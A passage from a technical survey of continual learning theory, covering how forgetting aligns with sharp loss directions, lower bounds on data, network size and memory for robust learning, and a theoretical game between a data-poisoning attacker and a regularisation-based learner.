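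Forgetting also depends on the order of the tasks, and tends to be lowest when dissimilar tasks come early and next to each other. For four or six tasks split equally between two kinds, strict alternation is the best order. Lin and colleagues found the same patterns in a small convolutional network on MNIST, averaging over three random seeds. An adversary who controls the order could use the formula to look for the worst sequence.

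### Updates along the sharpest directions

In linear regression, the curvature of the old task's loss with respect to the weights depends only on the data, but in a deep network it also depends on the weights' current values. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on the weights makes forgetting much worse in deep networks.

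They start at a minimum of the old task's loss, where the slope is zero. A weight update Δθ then raises the loss by approximately

½ · α · ‖Δθ‖² · (average curvature)

The average is over all directions in which the weights could move. It equals tr(H)/N, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss and N is the number of weights. The alignment α compares the curvature along the actual update with this average:

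α = N · ΔθᵀHΔθ / (tr(H) · ‖Δθ‖²)

An update in a random direction has an alignment of 1 on average. The old loss is steep in very few directions, so an update has high alignment only if much of it lies along them.

Peng and colleagues measured α in three settings. In the first, a ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and a small MLP-Mixer learned ten classes of CIFAR-100 and then another ten. In the second, the transformer and the MLP-Mixer went from classifying images to classifying the sentiment of sentences. In the third, linear networks of up to ten layers learned MNIST and then a version with randomly rotated input vectors.

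Nearly 10% of the new task's update, measured by squared length, lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions. A random update would have had only 0.06% there, so the real update's share was about 170 times larger. This alignment multiplied forgetting by about a thousand, which is more than 170 probably because the update was also concentrated along the very sharpest of these directions. Random weight changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting. The approximation matched the actual rise in loss most closely at the start of the new task, and terms it omits also contributed to the rise.

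The alignment persisted when the old task used images and the new one used text, so similar data cannot fully explain it. The architecture and the training algorithm store no information about the old task. Peng and colleagues conclude that this information must pass through the weights, which are the only thing the new task inherits.

### How low-rank weights cause the alignment

To find the mechanism, they analysed a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix per layer:

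f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

The analysis assumes that training on the old task used L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. This penalty leaves the weight matrices with low or nearly low rank, so they pass on a few combinations of their inputs strongly and almost block the rest.

For a given layer i, let A be the product of the matrices below it and B the product of those above it. A change ΔWᵢ to the layer changes the outputs on the old inputs X₁ by

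B · ΔWᵢ · A · X₁

The new task's gradient at the same layer is

Bᵀ · E · Aᵀ

where E combines the new task's errors with its inputs. A and B appear in both expressions. The gradient therefore points mostly in directions that the old network passes on strongly, and these are also the directions in which a change to the layer has the largest effect on the old outputs.

Suppose B multiplies 10 of 100 directions by 1 and the other 90 by 0.1, and the new errors are spread evenly over all 100. If we ignore A, the squared length of the gradient is 10 in the strong directions and 0.9 in the weak ones. About 92% of the update's squared length is therefore in the 10 directions to which the old task is most sensitive, and α is 8.4.

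For the first step of training on the new task, Peng and colleagues prove that α is at least about

N / (2d · erank(S^(2(1 − 1/L))))

Here d is the number of inputs, L is the number of layers, and N = Ld² is the number of weights. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values that describe how the old labels depend on the old inputs. The effective rank of a matrix with singular values σᵢ is erank = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ². It equals the ordinary rank if all the nonzero singular values are equal, and is lower if a few dominate.

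Take d = 100 and an effective rank of 10 for S:

- With one layer, N is 10,000. The exponent is zero, which turns every singular value into 1 and raises the effective rank to 100. The bound is 10,000/(2 · 100 · 100) = 0.5.
- With two layers, N is 20,000. The exponent is 1, so the effective rank stays at 10. The bound is 20,000/(2 · 100 · 10) = 10.

The one-layer bound is uninformative, because an alignment of 1 means no alignment. The two-layer bound means that the first update does at least about ten times as much damage as a random update of the same size. The bound rises with depth. With ten layers, it is 50 if S has ten equal nonzero singular values, and higher if they are unequal, because the larger exponent gives the largest ones more weight.

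Experiments on MNIST also found that rank made no difference to the alignment in one-layer networks, but that alignment was inversely proportional to rank in networks with two or more layers.

### Projecting on both sides of a layer

Gradient projection protects each layer's response to old inputs, which accounts for A, the layers below, but not B, the layers above. Leaving out B matters most at the first layer, where the inputs are images. Images vary in too many directions for a projection to protect them all without stopping learning, and B still steers the update towards sensitive directions. In the experiments, gradient projection reduced the alignment from about 1,000 to about 100.

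Peng and colleagues therefore add a second projection, which they call backGP. For each layer, it uses the gradients of the old tasks' losses with respect to the layer's outputs, and removes their main directions from later updates. These are the results for the projection method GPM, with final accuracy in per cent and forgetting as the fall in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, GPM | Accuracy, with backGP | Forgetting, GPM | Forgetting, with backGP |
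|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 80.19 | 86.32 | 8.97 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 77.56 | 89.75 | 14.89 | 0.35 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 25 tasks | 63.49 | 72.70 | 13.55 | 0.06 |

Both versions in the table use spectral regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weight matrices from becoming low-rank. Over three projection methods and the three benchmarks, backGP itself reduced forgetting by an average of 8.1 points and raised final accuracy by 5.9. The paper's headline figures, 10.8 and 12.7, also include the gains from spectral regularisation. With backGP, however, the GPM models learned each new task 2 to 4 points less well.

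Other measurements support the proposed mechanism. With backGP, the alignment fell, while the size of the updates and the average curvature stayed the same or grew. The comparison depends on the setup. Every task had its own output layer, and many of the other parameters were frozen after the first task. Without some of that freezing, the baseline methods still forgot catastrophically.

### An adversarial update without an adversary

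The alignment that Peng and colleagues call adversarial involves no attacker. An ordinary weight update from training on the new task raises the loss on unaltered old inputs. An evasion attack changes the input instead of the weights, so the result helps explain forgetting but does not yet explain why an old task should become easier to attack.

Poisoning, like forgetting, does its damage by changing the weights. According to the formula for the rise in loss, a poisoner can increase the damage by making the update larger or by aligning it better with the sharp directions. The poisoning experiments did not measure alignment, so it is unclear which of these their attacks achieved.

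Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes the new data are a random transformation of the old data, and that it covers only linear networks, the first step of the new task, and second-order effects. They expect the alignment to strengthen over the next few steps and then weaken, as the network learns new features and its weights gain rank.

These models also suggest a link between forgetting and attacks on inputs. Repeated gradient steps keep multiplying the update by the new task's matrix of second derivatives, which turns the update towards the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Multi-step attacks such as PGD do something similar to an input. This is only an analogy. Even if it holds, it shows that both processes find sharp directions, one among the weights and the other among the inputs, but not that a weight update makes the model more sensitive to changes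 in its inputs.

The theory also rules out losing robustness without forgetting, because Peng and colleagues assume that the old inputs X₁ are whitened, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. Let M be the single matrix that a linear network applies to its input. With squared-error loss, changing the best M by ΔM raises the old loss by ½‖ΔM X₁‖², which equals ½‖ΔM‖² for whitened inputs. M is also the gradient of the outputs with respect to the input, so under this assumption the network cannot become more sensitive to perturbations without forgetting. Yet GPM lost robustness on the MNIST benchmarks with almost no forgetting. To explain that result, a model needs old inputs that leave some directions unused.

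### A boundary that moves closer without forgetting

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. A linear classifier has two weights, w = (1, 0), and decides between two classes by the sign of w·x. An input from the old task is x = (1, 0), so its score is 1. Its distance from the decision boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = 1

The new task's inputs lie along the second axis, and training on them moves the weights to (1, 2). The score of the old input is still 1, so a test on clean inputs would detect no change. But the length of w is now √5, so the input's distance to the boundary has fallen to 1/√5, or about 0.45. An attacker can reach the boundary by moving the input to (0.8, −0.4). Most of that movement is along the second axis, which had no effect on the score before the new task.

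Exact gradient projection would allow this update, because (0, 2) is at right angles to the old input. Double Gradient Projection, from *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, is meant to prevent such updates by also protecting the gradient with respect to the input.

Now suppose there are T tasks, each with its own axis and a weight of 1. The length of w is √T, so each task's input is 1/√T from the boundary. That is 0.5 with four tasks and 0.1 with a hundred. If the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, as in most image experiments, an ε of only 1/T is enough to reach the boundary.

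A classifier trained on all the tasks together would do no better, because no choice of shared weights can keep all T inputs further than 1/√T from the boundary. The equal-weight example therefore does not show that learning in sequence is harmful. Other limits on robust learning also apply to jointly trained models. The example also does not reproduce the finding of Khan and colleagues that older tasks are easier to attack, since every task's input is the same distance from the boundary.

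A small change to the example produces both effects. Suppose that a penalty on large weights shrinks the old weights by 10% during each new task, while the new task's weight reaches 1. After ten tasks, the oldest weight is 0.9⁹ = 0.39 and the length of w is 2.15. The newest task's input is 0.47 from the boundary and the oldest task's is 0.18, whereas joint training with equal weights would give 0.32 for every task. All ten scores are positive either way, so clean accuracy is 100%. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.25 can make the sequential classifier fail on the four oldest tasks, which reduces its robust accuracy to 60%, compared with 100% for the jointly trained classifier.

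In this version, the damage occurs because nothing keeps the old weights from shrinking once the old data are gone. To test whether the same thing happens in real networks, experimenters could vary the penalty and measure robust accuracy by task age.

### Separate output weights

Giving each task its own weights removes the effect in the linear case. The old task keeps the weights (1, 0) and the new one gets (0, 2), so training on the new task leaves the old task's distance at 1. This requires knowing which task each input belongs to.

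In class-incremental learning, giving each class its own weights is not enough to protect an old class, because the model compares the classes' scores. Suppose an old class has weights (1, 0) and a new class has weights (0, 2). On the input (1, 0), the old class scores 1 and the new class scores 0, so the margin is 1. The difference between the weight vectors is (1, −2), which again has length √5, so the input lies 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 from the boundary with the new class, the same distance as with shared weights.

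In a deep network, separate output weights sit on top of shared hidden layers. If the old task's score is v·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the shared layers and v is the old task's own weight vector, then its gradient with respect to the input is

J(x)ᵀv

where J(x) contains the derivatives of φ. Later training leaves v alone but changes φ and J. It can therefore keep the old score on a clean input and still make it more sensitive to perturbation. This could account for part of the extra fragility that Mi and colleagues' replay networks showed in the task-incremental scenario.

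Backward projection might help preserve robustness on the old task. In a deep linear network with separate outputs, exact backward projection leaves the old task's entire input–output map unchanged, for perturbed inputs as well as clean ones. Exact forward projection protects only the directions spanned by the stored inputs. In a nonlinear network, the upper layers respond differently to a perturbed image, and backGP removes only the main directions, so any protection would be approximate. Peng and colleagues tested their models on unaltered images. Running AutoAttack on models trained with and without backGP would show whether backward projection also preserves robustness.

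### What a proof for deep networks would need

The nearest published analysis concerns the margin. *STABLE* (2026) assumes that, close to the weights θ* learned earlier, each class's score changes by at most C times the distance the weights move. The correct class's score can then fall by at most C‖θ − θ*‖ and a rival's can rise by the same amount, so the margin on an old example shrinks by at most

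2C‖θ − θ*‖

This limits how much the score can fall at a fixed input, but not how close the boundary can move to that input. In the two-weight example, the distance to the boundary more than halved even though the score did not fall. Bounding the distance would require the same kind of condition at every input within ε of the old example, not just at the example itself.

An upper bound of this sort would also not explain why the damage happens. For that, a theorem would have to show that ordinary training on a new task makes the old score more sensitive to the input, relative to the margin. To first order, an update Δθ changes the input gradient of the margin m by

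(∂²m/∂x∂θ) Δθ

The proof would need to show that new-task updates align with the directions that this matrix of mixed derivatives amplifies, even when the margin on the clean input barely changes. The low-rank argument of Peng and colleagues is a natural place to start, since the old network's weight matrices appear in these derivatives too. But their argument shows alignment with the curvature matrix of the old loss, not with the matrix of mixed derivatives.

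The theorem would also need a comparison with joint training, because the 1/√T example shows that sharing weights does some harm even when the model learns all the tasks at once. The extra damage would have to grow with a task's age to explain the pattern that Khan and colleagues reported.

Finally, the margin and its gradient at the clean input give only a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, so the argument would have to hold throughout the region an attacker can reach. This limitation may be why Double Gradient Projection helped so little on Split-CIFAR100.

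## Lower bounds on data, network size and memory

The linear models show how a new task can damage an old one, but a different learner might avoid that damage. Lower bounds give an amount of data, parameters or memory below which no learner in some broad class can succeed. Most of the published bounds concern either robustness on a single task or forgetting without an attacker, so most of their implications for the robustness of old tasks have to be inferred.

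### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs from class y are Gaussian in d dimensions, with mean yθ* and variance σ² in each coordinate. The vector θ* has length √d, so its typical coordinate has size 1. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), which in high dimensions is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate.

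One example (x, y) is still enough to learn an accurate classifier. With high probability, the linear classifier with weights w = yx misclassifies at most 1% of new inputs, because the weak signals in all d coordinates add up while the noise mostly cancels.

A rough calculation shows why robustness needs more examples. An attacker who changes every coordinate by ε can lower the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise, so this drop is about εσd. The score averages d, so the attack succeeds once ε is around 1/σ. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, which reduces the drop due to noise to about εσd/√n. This stays below d if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is a constant times ε²√d at the highest noise level. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for ε up to 1/4.

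They also prove that no algorithm can do much better, however much computing power it has. If θ* is random and the learner has only

n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d

examples, where c is a constant, its expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing. With so few examples, the best estimate of θ* is usually no larger than ε in any coordinate. The attacker can therefore subtract this estimate from every input of the positive class and add it to every input of the negative class. Given what the examples reveal, the two classes then look identical, and any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The attacker does not even need to know which classifier the learner chose.

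The result depends on the data. In a second problem from the same paper, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network there fitted its training images even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without one.

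### What a small replay memory can keep

Schmidt and colleagues consider a single task, so applying their bound to replay is an inference. The bound applies most directly to GDumb, which trains a new network on only its stored examples. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 examples, and each task needs one example for accuracy and 50 for robustness. If the tasks have nothing in common and share the memory equally, the learner can stay accurate on 1,000 tasks but robust on only 20. With 21 to 1,000 tasks, a standard test for forgetting would not detect the lack of robustness.

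Most replay methods also keep the network's weights, which hold information about examples that are no longer in the memory. In the Gaussian problem, the average of n examples takes about as much storage as one example, yet it gives a robust classifier if n is large enough. The theorem therefore sets a minimum on how many examples a learner must see, not on how much it must store. It applies to a replay learner only to the extent that later training erases what the weights held and the learner has to recover it from the memory. This may have happened to the replay networks of Mi and colleagues, which were less fragile in the task-incremental scenario when the memory was larger.

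The additional examples do not all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into one part for ordinary accuracy and another for the stability of predictions under perturbation. The second part does not involve the labels, so a learner can reduce it with unlabelled data. A deployed model that still receives inputs from its old tasks might maintain its robustness this way, even with few stored examples.

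### Parameters and sensitivity

A model's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the length of the input change that causes it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a small network must have a large Lipschitz constant if it fits noisy data closely. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance σ², and a model f with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions with a mean squared error of at most σ² − η. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

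Lip(f) ≥ constant · (η/σ) · √(nd/p)

The theorem assumes that the parameters are limited in size and that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function's output stays close to its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.

The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits random labels of +1 and −1. The function varies so little on typical inputs that it cannot equal +1 on a sizeable share of them and −1 on another. The smaller of the two shares is at most about exp(−d/L²), so the function fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving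 for L gives the bound, which is nearly the best possible because a model with n(d + 1) parameters can store every training point and put a smooth bump around each.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with results from the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, though they call the comparison highly speculative. If the images vary in only 15 to 150 directions, a robust network needs, by this law, roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million.

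Later work relaxes the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the same bound for inputs with heavier tails, as long as the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For larger networks it proves a weaker bound, which cannot be improved for some of these inputs. Peter also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved, up to one logarithmic factor, the original conjecture behind the law, which concerns two-layer networks with weights of any size. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from regression to classification. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) assumes no isoperimetry and obtains a bound that grows only as n^(1/d).

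### The size bound over many tasks

Now suppose a network of fixed size learns T tasks with n₀ examples each. The total number of examples is Tn₀, so the bound becomes

√T · √(n₀d/p)

No published theorem states this for continual learning, but Bubeck and Sellke's result covers mixtures of different input distributions, so the tasks do not have to be similar. However, with the constants in their theorem, ten tasks and 95% confidence require at least 74,000 examples per task, more than the whole MNIST training set.

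With 100,000 examples per task, 100 dimensions and ten million parameters, the bound is 1 for one task, 3.2 for ten and 10 for a hundred, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Each tenfold increase in tasks multiplies the bound by 3.2 unless the number of parameters also grows tenfold. A network that adds the same number of parameters for every task therefore keeps the bound constant. The assumption of isoperimetry matters greatly here. Without it, the n^(1/d) bound would rise by only 2.3% with ten times as many tasks.

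The bound counts only data that the final model fits with error below the noise level, so data from forgotten tasks does not count. If the model fits only the latest task, the bound is the same as for a single task. Forgetting can therefore allow a small network to be smooth. A learner can also avoid the bound by stopping training once its error reaches the noise level, as Bubeck and Sellke point out.

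The theorem depends on the final model and the data but not on the order in which the data arrived, so the same bound applies to a network of the same size trained on all the tasks at once. The size bound may help explain why a network becomes more fragile as the number of tasks grows, but it cannot explain why Mi and colleagues' sequentially trained networks were more fragile than a jointly trained one.

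Nor does a large Lipschitz constant guarantee low robust accuracy on an old task, since the steep part of the function may lie far from that task's inputs. Bubeck and Sellke leave the relation between the two as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it. If perturbations have length at most ρ and the clean training error is R, the robust training error is at most

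(√R + Lρ)²

The robust test error cannot be lower than the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.25, R = 0.09 and Lρ = 0.1, the robust error is at most 0.16 in training and at least 0.25 in testing, a gap of at least 0.09. But in the same example, the gap in clean error is at least 0.16. The argument therefore shows overfitting to noise but gives little information about the damage an attacker adds.

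### Remembering every acceptable solution

A learner's memory includes its weights and anything else it carries from one task to the next. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what this memory must contain if the learner never forgets. They judge success on a task by a yes-or-no criterion, such as an error below some limit. Each task then has a set of acceptable weight settings, and a learner that never forgets must always find weights that are in the sets of all tasks so far.

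Suppose task 1 accepts settings 2, 5 and 9 out of ten possible settings. A learner that remembers only setting 5 has solved task 1, but if task 2 accepts settings 2 and 3, it can no longer tell that 2 would satisfy both. To be safe against every possible next task, it must remember all three. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. More generally, they group together settings that no possible task could tell apart, and the learner must be able to reconstruct at least one setting from each group that all tasks so far accept. Their theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the possible tasks are varied enough to single out each group. They think the result is one reason replay, which approximately stores the old tasks, tends to work better than regularisation.

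They also prove that never forgetting is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for it in general unless P = NP. Finding a setting acceptable to all tasks is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. The proof combines this fact with known hardness results for polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, and tropical hypersurfaces, which are surfaces made of flat pieces.

The paper's example for polytopes is a linear model that must predict every label to within a fixed tolerance. This example does not seem to support the conclusion, because each training point gives two linear inequalities, and a learner that stores them can find a common solution in polynomial time by linear programming. This objection does not apply to the case of tropical hypersurfaces.

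Because the criterion can be anything, it can also require robust accuracy. This extension is an inference, and its conditions would need checking. In the linear example with tolerance τ, robustness to changes of up to ε per coordinate turns the requirement on a point (x, y) into

|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁ ≤ τ

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The acceptable settings still form a polytope, but all of them now have small weights. Robust tasks may therefore be unable to single out every setting, as the memory theorem requires.

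### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, put a number on the memory. Their learner sees each task once, can draw as many examples from it as it likes, and must end with a single classifier whose error on every task is at most α. Some classifier in a known class fits all the tasks perfectly. The class has VC dimension v, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way, and each data point takes b bits to store. For some such classes, a sequence of T + 1 tasks requires at least a constant times

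T · v · b / α

bits of memory. This is roughly the cost of storing enough examples to learn every task separately, so learning in sequence brings no saving in the worst case. The bound holds even for improper learners, which may output a classifier from outside the class.

The proof treats continual learning as communication among three parties. Alice holds the data of the first T tasks, Bob holds the data of the last task, and Charlie must classify one test point. Alice runs the learner on her tasks and passes its memory to Bob, who continues training on his task and passes the updated memory to Charlie. Charlie is needed because without him Alice could send Bob one classifier that fits her tasks, and Bob could correct it with his own data. The corrected classifier might take a great many bits to describe, and the proof can count those bits only in Bob's message to Charlie.

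In the simplest case, Alice has one secret item out of B, with label 1, and Bob has half of the remaining items, all with label 0. Charlie receives either Alice's item or one of Bob's and must tell which. Either Alice reveals something about her item, or Bob must use on the order of B bits to describe his set. The full construction gives Alice about Tv secret items and sets B to Tv. Alice does not know which item the test will concern, so she reveals almost nothing about it if her message is much shorter than Tv bits, and Bob must then send on the order of B bits. Chen and colleagues bring in the factor b by replacing the single items with lines in a finite plane.

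Repeated passes over the tasks help enormously. With c passes, a learner needs only about

(T/α)^(2/c) · v · b

bits, up to smaller factors. For 100 tasks and 1% error, the first factor is 10,000 with two passes, 100 with four and 10 with eight. After a number of passes proportional to log(T/α), the memory is close to what a single task requires. The algorithm resembles boosting, in which each new classifier concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong and the final answer is a vote. A proper learner, which must output a classifier from the class, benefits far less, since c passes can reduce its memory by a factor of at most about c³.

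Many continual learners cannot go back to earlier tasks, but replay lets them revisit a stored sample of the data. Chen and colleagues see their algorithm as a sign that replay is the most promising approach. However, the sample takes up memory, so replay does not give the full benefit of a second pass.

### When a fixed summary is enough

These are worst-case bounds, and some problems are much easier. For regression-type problems, *PMF-CL* (2026) gives a method that uses memory that grows with the square of the number of parameters but not with the number of tasks. In linear regression, this is possible because the total squared error depends on the data only through the sums of xxᵀ, yx and y². A learner can add each new task's examples to these sums, discard the examples, and still minimise the total error.

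The same summary is not enough for robustness. The following example is an illustration, not a published result. If an attacker can change each coordinate by ε, the worst squared error on a point is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

Expanding the square produces a term with the absolute error |y − w·x|, and the stored sums do not determine the total of these absolute errors. Consider one task with the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), and another with (√2, 0) and (0, √2), where the first number is the input and the second the label. The sums of x², xy and y² are 2, 0 and 2 for both tasks. With w = 1, the clean squared error is 4 on both, but with ε = 0.1, the worst-case error is 4.42 on the first task and 4.59 on the second. A learner that kept only the sums could therefore preserve its clean performance perfectly but be unable to calculate its worst-case error.

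### Which problems are robustly learnable

A proper learner, which must choose its classifier from a given class, may fail to learn robustly however much data and memory it has. In ordinary learning from independent examples, any class with finite VC dimension can be learned by picking a classifier from the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that this approach can fail under evasion attacks. They construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples, even though some classifier in the class is perfectly robust on the task.

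In the basic form of the construction, every classifier labels all the clean points correctly but mislabels some isolated points, called holes, that the attacker can reach from some of the clean points. No two classifiers share a hole. A limited sample does not show which classifier has its holes away from the rest of the data, so a learner that must pick one will often pick badly. A majority vote among any three classifiers removes the problem, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. More generally, Montasser and colleagues prove that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper learner, although the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension.

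Their theorem concerns one task and sets no limit on memory. Together with the result on repeated passes, it suggests that a continual learner should be allowed to combine several classifiers by voting. The inference is less clear for neural networks, which Chen and colleagues already count as improper learners.

### Bounds that combine robustness and sequence

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) comes closest to treating both together. In each round, an adversary shows the learner a perturbed input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals the clean input and the true label. If some classifier in the class is robustly correct on the whole sequence, the smallest mistake bound a learner can guarantee equals the adversarial Littlestone dimension.

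This dimension is the depth of the deepest decision tree that the adversary can use. Each node holds two clean inputs, one for each label, that the adversary can perturb into the same point. For every path down the tree, some classifier in the class must be robustly correct along it. The adversary walks down the tree and always declares the learner's prediction wrong, which forces one mistake per level. The optimal learner tracks every classifier consistent with the past and chooses its predictions so that each mistake lowers the dimension of this set by at least one. If no classifier is robustly correct throughout, the learner can still keep its excess mistakes over n rounds to about √(Ln), up to a logarithmic factor, where L is the dimension.

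The adversary may return to old inputs at any time, so the first result also bounds how often this learner can fail on them. But the learner avoids forgetting by keeping the whole set of consistent classifiers, and the theorem does not bound the memory this takes. The theorem bounds mistakes made as inputs arrive, not robust accuracy on task 1 after the last task. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) also combines perturbations with a sequence, but it compares the learner with the best classifier under perturbation, which is an easier standard to meet.

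Other recent theory bounds ordinary error over a sequence of tasks:

| Work | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) | The gap between training and test error, which shrinks as the replay memory and the current task's data grow |
| *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) | The total number of examples needed when tasks share a representation |
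| *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) | The average error over tasks, given a memory with about equally many examples of each |
| *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) | The expected rise in error on old tasks under different learning-rate schedules |

Peng and colleagues' geometric account of forgetting also concerns clean inputs, while *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* covers an adversary who corrupts the training data. None of these results gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy that a learner with limited memory can keep on an old task.

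The memory bound of Chen and colleagues also applies to robust learners wherever the hard tasks have a robust solution, because a classifier with a robust error of at most α also has a clean error of at most α. No theorem yet shows that staying robust on old tasks takes more memory than staying accurate on them, though Schmidt and colleagues proved the analogous result for the number of examples.

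## Proved limits when an adversary poisons the task sequence

Most of the bounds on data, network size and memory assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan drop that assumption for regularisation-based methods in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (ICML 2026). They study whether such a learner can still reach the right answer in the long run if an adversary keeps corrupting its tasks. This depends on how often the adversary attacks, how large the changes are, and whether they shift the average of the data.

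### A game between attacker and defender

On task t, the learner picks the weights w that minimise

(average loss on task t) + ½ (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (w − wₜ₋₁)

EWC is one way of choosing the matrix Hₜ, which sets how strongly the weights resist moving in each direction.

The attacker adds a perturbation ηₜ to the inputs and labels of task t, and the defender chooses Hₜ. They compete over the excess risk R, which is the model's expected loss over all tasks so far minus the lowest loss that any single model could reach:

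min over Hₜ, max over ηₜ of R(wₜ), subject to E‖ηₜ‖² ≤ M

M is the attacker's budget for each poisoned task. Hu and Duan assume the attacker can see the current model and data. This is a strong assumption, since Pawlak and colleagues did serious damage without any access to the model.

Neither side has the data from earlier tasks, so neither can calculate the excess risk exactly. Hu and Duan approximate it using the curvature of each task's loss. In this approximation, the attacker does best by putting all the noise in the one direction that moves the weights most harmfully, given the curvature of all the tasks so far. Peng and colleagues found that ordinary training on a new task also tends to move the weights in directions where the old loss is sharply curved, but here the attacker chooses such directions deliberately.

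Hu and Duan call an attack frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed limit. An attack is bounded if M grows more slowly than T, and unbounded if M grows at least as fast as T. It is shifted if the poison changes the average of the data, and non-shifted if it only adds noise with a mean of zero. Their main results are:

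| Tasks poisoned | Size of the poison | Shifts the average? | Does the excess risk fall to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee is possible |
| A fixed share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee is possible |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes, if the learner checks for suspicious tasks |
| A fixed share | Bounded | No | Yes, and faster with a redesigned Hₜ |

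### A running average under attack

The simplest continual learner estimates a single number, w*. Each task supplies one noisy reading of it, yₜ, and the learner keeps the average of all the readings:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (yₜ − wₜ₋₁)/t

With squared-error loss, this is the update rule above with Hₜ = t − 1. The non-adversarial noise averages out over many tasks, so only the poison has a lasting effect.

If an attacker adds 1 to the readings of 10% of the tasks, the average over all tasks is wrong by 0.1, however many tasks arrive. If the attacker poisons only 10 tasks in total, the error falls from 0.1 after 100 tasks to 0.01 after 1,000, because unpoisoned readings make up a growing share of the average.

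Now suppose the attacker adds zero-mean noise of variance M to every reading. The variance of the average is M/T, which approaches zero as T grows if M is fixed, but stays constant if M grows in proportion to T.

### Why frequent attacks succeed

A learner could weight the tasks differently, but Hu and Duan prove that no choice of Hₜ guarantees convergence against the attacks in the first two rows of the table. Their proof uses the same one-number problem. Let cₜ = Hₜ/(1 + Hₜ) be the weight that the learner gives to its old estimate. Its error then follows

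wₜ − w* = cₜ(wₜ₋₁ − w*) + (1 − cₜ)(noise + ηₜ)

If the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every task, the expected error after T tasks is

Δ + (c₁c₂⋯c_T)(w₀ − w* − Δ)

If the product of the weights stays above zero, part of the learner's initial error remains permanently, so the learner fails even without an attacker. If the product falls to zero, the learner converges to w* + Δ.

The proof for unbounded noise is similar. Once the learner has forgotten its starting point, its weights on the T readings add up to 1. The squares of those weights then add up to at least 1/T, so the expected squared error is at least M/T. This bound does not vanish if M grows as fast as T.

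Hu and Duan call the cause an identifiability crisis, in which a poisoned task looks like a legitimate change in the data. For example, if a sensor's readings rise by 1, the world may have changed or someone may have tampered with the sensor. A defender who resists every such change also fails to learn from the legitimate ones.

The proof, however, contains no legitimate changes, because every task has the same distribution. It relies on poisoned data about w* looking exactly like honest data about w* + Δ. No learner could tell these apart, even one that stored every reading and retrained from scratch, so in this example the impossibility extends well beyond regularisation-based methods.

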